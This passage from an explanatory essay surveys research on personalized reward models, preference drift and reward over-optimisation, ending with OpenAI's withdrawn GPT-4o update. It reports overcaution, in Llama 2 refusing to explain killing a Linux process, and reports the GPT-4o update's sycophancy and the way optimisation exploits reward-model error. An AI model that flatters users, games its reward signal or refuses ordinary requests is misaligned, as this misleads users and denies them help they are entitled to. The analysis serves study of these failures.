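$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model has the true context, and the second is the error added by guessing the context wrongly. Suppose that, for the reader who wants long replies at weekends, the true value of the long reply is 3 points higher on Sunday. A reward model estimates this difference as 2.5 with the correct day, but as −2.5 if it wrongly infers that the day is Monday. The total error is then 5.5 points, of which 5 come from the wrong day. Retraining greatly reduced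 the first kind of error, but the Chatbot Arena results suggest that the second kind is harder to reduce when nobody has recorded the context.

### Learning a person's standard from a few choices

A developer could instead infer the context from a person's earlier choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that reads a few pairs one person has labelled and produces a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model receives $z$ along with each reply, which gives

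$$P(a \succ b \mid z) = \sigma\left(r(a,z) - r(b,z)\right).$$

The encoder returns a probability distribution over $z$, which is wide when the labels leave the person's standard unclear. The system can therefore pick the questions that would narrow the distribution most. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance.

For the language tests, the researchers used quality scores from a public dataset to simulate two users, one who always chose the more helpful reply and one who always chose the more honest one. With Llama 2 as the base model, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 47 percent of their choices and the new method predicted 76 percent. With four simulated users and the smaller GPT-2 model, the figures were 53 and 61 percent.

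These gains are an upper estimate for real users. The researchers removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, so with two users, one always chose the reply the other rejected. No single score could do better than chance on a balanced set of such pairs. Real users agree about many replies, and a shared score already predicts those choices.

Many later systems put the user's earlier choices in the reward model's prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems respond to what the user had chosen. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that each user appeared to have the opposite taste. Only 14 percent of the predictions that had been correct changed. Yet in one case, removing the history reduced accuracy on the training data from 97 to 48 percent. The researchers suspect that the models rely on clues such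 as the topics a user has asked about, and rely little on which replies the user liked.

Their alternative changes a small set of the reward model's weights for each user. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the network's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected reply, and let $v$ be a direction associated with high reward. Each past choice changes the weight matrix $W$ to

$$W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

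where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A new reply with representation $k$ then moves along $v$ in proportion to $(k^+ - k^-)\cdot k$, so it gains if it resembles replies the user chose and loses if it resembles those she rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the change exactly. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods, though at least one of their datasets uses the simulated users from Poddar's group.

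Choices alone may not contain enough information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) includes a proof that a model which sees only a new person's choices in its prompt can't adapt correctly to every possible reward function. The proposed remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In the paper's model of decision-making, evidence for one reply builds up at a rate equal to the score gap $d$, plus random noise, until it reaches one of two thresholds. The choices then follow Bradley-Terry, and people decide faster when the gap is large. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, a standard result for this model is that

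$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}} = 2d.$$

For a gap of 2.20, the average choice is 0.80 and the average time is 0.18 units. For a gap of 0.20, they are 0.10 and 0.25. The ratio of average choice to average time is therefore eleven times as large for the first gap, which is correct because the first gap is eleven times the second. But the formula assumes that only the score gap affects speed. If a labeller slows down because she is tired, her preferences will look weaker than they are.

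### Labels from real users

Few datasets contain many choices by the same real person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) drew test sets from Chatbot Arena, with 131 users and a median of seven preference pairs each, and from PRISM, with 723 users and a median of 22. *P-GenRM* (2026), which describes a reward model that writes out its evaluation before scoring, uses the same sources and needs three past choices per user. Other results attributed to PRISM use no human choices. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o made the choices while role-playing 1,500 PRISM participants from their self-descriptions.

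Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, checked whether individual terms improve predictions of real people's choices. Their reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $e$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each reply, and $V$ reduces it to a few scores. Everyone shares the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ contains one user's differences from them. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population.

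The researchers used data from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Fitting the shared weights raised accuracy from about 64 to 67 percent. Adding the individual terms then lowered it by 0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For new users, adding individual terms fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the shared weights alone. The individual terms didn't help on the PRISM dataset either.

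The researchers tested whether their method could find individual preferences by planting two opposing tastes in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so the method would probably have detected strong, stable differences of that kind. It might still miss weaker differences, or ones that the reward model's 4,096 numbers don't capture.

They also found that the published gains of an earlier method, LoRe, came from a bug. Its code stored the chosen replies as plain text and the rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick out the chosen reply from punctuation alone. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

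This is the strongest evidence here for a shared score, because it comes from real choices and many of the users supplied plenty of data. But Eldagla and colleagues gave each person one fixed set of weights. If someone prefers lists in the morning and plain sentences in the evening, her weights average the two, just as a pooled reward model does. The experiment tests for lasting differences between people and would miss most changes within one person.

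*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best existing reward models reach only 76 percent accuracy on personal preferences. The questions came from real users. Language models listed criteria based on each user's description of what they needed, and human annotators checked the lists. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one reply to meet the user's wishes and another to miss them, and human raters judged both to be of high general quality. The 76 percent figure is weak evidence of whether reward models can use personal information, because the models in that comparison received none. It mostly reflects how often a user's wishes match what people generally want.

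When the researchers added the user's history to the prompt, the reward models' accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of criteria for the current question. Giving reward models this list restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level. With the dataset's own criteria for each user, accuracy was nearly perfect. As with the pizza essays, reward models can apply a clear written context but have trouble inferring it from a user's history.

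### Changes the user has not announced

All these methods treat a person's history as evidence of one lasting taste. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that taste changes. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, participants rated six preferences it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of these experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

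This is direct evidence that some everyday preferences shift within weeks, although the preferences were about things like food and work habits, not chatbot replies. The count also includes any changes that would have happened without an event, so part of it may be ordinary inconsistency in survey answers.

The researchers used the results to set how often preferences change in 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. Each test question offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

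All 25 language models in the test picked the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since succeeded, answered 52.8 percent of questions correctly. The test is harder than ordinary use because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. For two of the newest models, showing only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence stating the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

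The history may not contain enough information to determine the right answer on the test. A new chief executive might want direct advice, or she might value a patient discussion more than before. If the history doesn't show which, a good assistant would ask her, but a multiple-choice question doesn't allow that.

### How optimisation magnifies an error

Supplying context is worthwhile only if users would notice the difference. A small error in a reward model could be harmless if it left the language model's replies unchanged, but training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring replies, which are often the ones the reward model overrates.

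Suppose a language model writes 16 replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The replies' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, the chosen reply will score about 2.5 points above the mean. Half of that is quality and half is error, even though the error averages zero across all replies.

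Quality still improves in that example, but it can fall if training produces replies unlike any that people judged. Suppose that, compared with no reassurance, users value one sentence of it at 1 point, two sentences at 0 and three at −3. If labellers have only compared replies with no reassurance and replies with one sentence, a reward model may learn to add a point for every sentence of reassurance. It would then score three sentences at 3. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective would multiply the odds of three sentences over none by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

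Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimisation, in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Later work reduced over-optimisation by averaging several reward models or limiting how far training could push any one score. Such methods help when the reward models make different mistakes. If all of them learned from the same tired labellers, their average keeps those labellers' bias.

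Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. In the reassurance example, those comparisons would also contain at most one sentence of reassurance, so the reward model would pass. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the general problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to agree with labels, train the language model to score highly, and judge the result by other tests, but success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. The paper cites the example of Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Direct preference optimisation combines the first two stages but doesn't ensure that the resulting model does well in use.

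The wrong reward model can even score higher on held-out labels when labellers' judgments shift. The labeller who prefers reply A 90 percent of the time when fresh and 20 percent when tired might give 30 percent of her labels while fresh. A reward model that ranks B above A would then agree with 59 percent of her held-out labels, and one that ranks A above B would agree with 41 percent. A developer would choose the first, although it agrees with 10 percent of the judgments the labeller makes when fresh.

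Ma and colleagues measured how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the performance of a language model trained with it. They used each of six reward models to train a small language model, then had a larger model judge the replies against each user's criteria. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the most accurate reward models also produced the best language models, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier sets of personal preferences, and 0.37 for their own test, which they present as a faithful guide to performance. With only six reward models, though, a correlation has to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. These results still give reason not to assume a strong link.

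### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is a public example of a training target that went wrong in use. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, had concluded by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

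OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

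Suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the main signal and +2 on predicted thumbs-up ratings. If the ratings have 10 percent of the weight, the combined score is −0.7, and training discourages flattery. At 40 percent, the combined score is +0.2, and training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and decided to go ahead. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it partly repeated the signal that had caused the problem.

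Neither account includes evidence that people's preferences had drifted. The ratings came from current users, and newer ones would probably have been similar. The case mainly concerns the use of immediate approval as a stand-in for what is good for the user. Time matters here in a different way from drift, because someone may enjoy a flattering reply when she reads it and regret it after acting on it.

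OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and offer a choice of personalities, since a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional early trial for users, and a rule that bad behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure of regret than an instant rating. But as the Bob and Alice cases showed, a system that optimises for it may also raise its score by changing what satisfies people.

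### Checkable answers, rubrics and AI judges

Human preference scores are now only one part of the training target. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combined signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its written standard (the Model Spec), and whether users liked the answers. It didn't say how it weighted these signals or how much of the main one came from human comparisons.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't say what share of training depends on human preference scores, but developers' accounts make clear that not all of it does. Human data are expensive, and even a small contract costs about $500,000, so many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. A team that uses a ready-made model adopts judgments made earlier by people it never hired, under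 instructions it may not have seen.

Drift affects each substitute differently. If a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, labeller fatigue can't affect the result. The same is true if a program checks whether a response follows a simple instruction, such as beginning every sentence of a poem with the letter g.

When no program can check a reply, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge replies against it. But the judge may not follow the rubric. Pitis and colleagues instructed several models to give higher ratings to bad replies. A model that followed this instruction would almost never have agreed with the original human choices. GPT-4 Turbo still agreed with 39 percent of choices from Chatbot Arena, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct agreed with 70 percent. Newer judges may do better. Written rules also have to influence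 the reward. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic update.

A rubric's main advantage is that people can read it and see when it changes. If a developer replaces "reassure the user" with "give practical advice first", critics can object to the new rule. When refitting a reward model has the same effect, even the developer may not notice. But somebody has to decide when to revise the rubric. If readers grow tired of lists, a judge using a rubric that rewards lists will keep rewarding them until someone checks what readers want and changes the rule.

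### From shifting labels to changed behaviour

None of the studies discussed here measured drift in real labels and then traced its effect on a model trained on them. Zamaraeva and colleagues recorded shifts in their own labels but did not train a reward model on them. Li and colleagues measured changes in people's preferences and used them to build a test. Son and colleagues trained language models on shifting labels but simulated the shifts. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. OpenAI observed a change in behaviour but did not report any drift in its users' tastes.

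A company with timestamped labels could test whether labeller fatigue affects its trained models. It would assign comparisons to labellers in random order, so that the prompts at the start and end of a session were equally hard. It would then train one reward model on labels from the first half hour of each session and another on the same number from the last, and use each to train a copy of the same language model. Rested readers would compare the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. Comparing two more models, trained on random halves of the labels, would show how much difference to expect by chance. If readers preferred the model trained on early labels by no more than that chance difference, pooling fresh and tired judgments would be a minor problem for that company's assistant.
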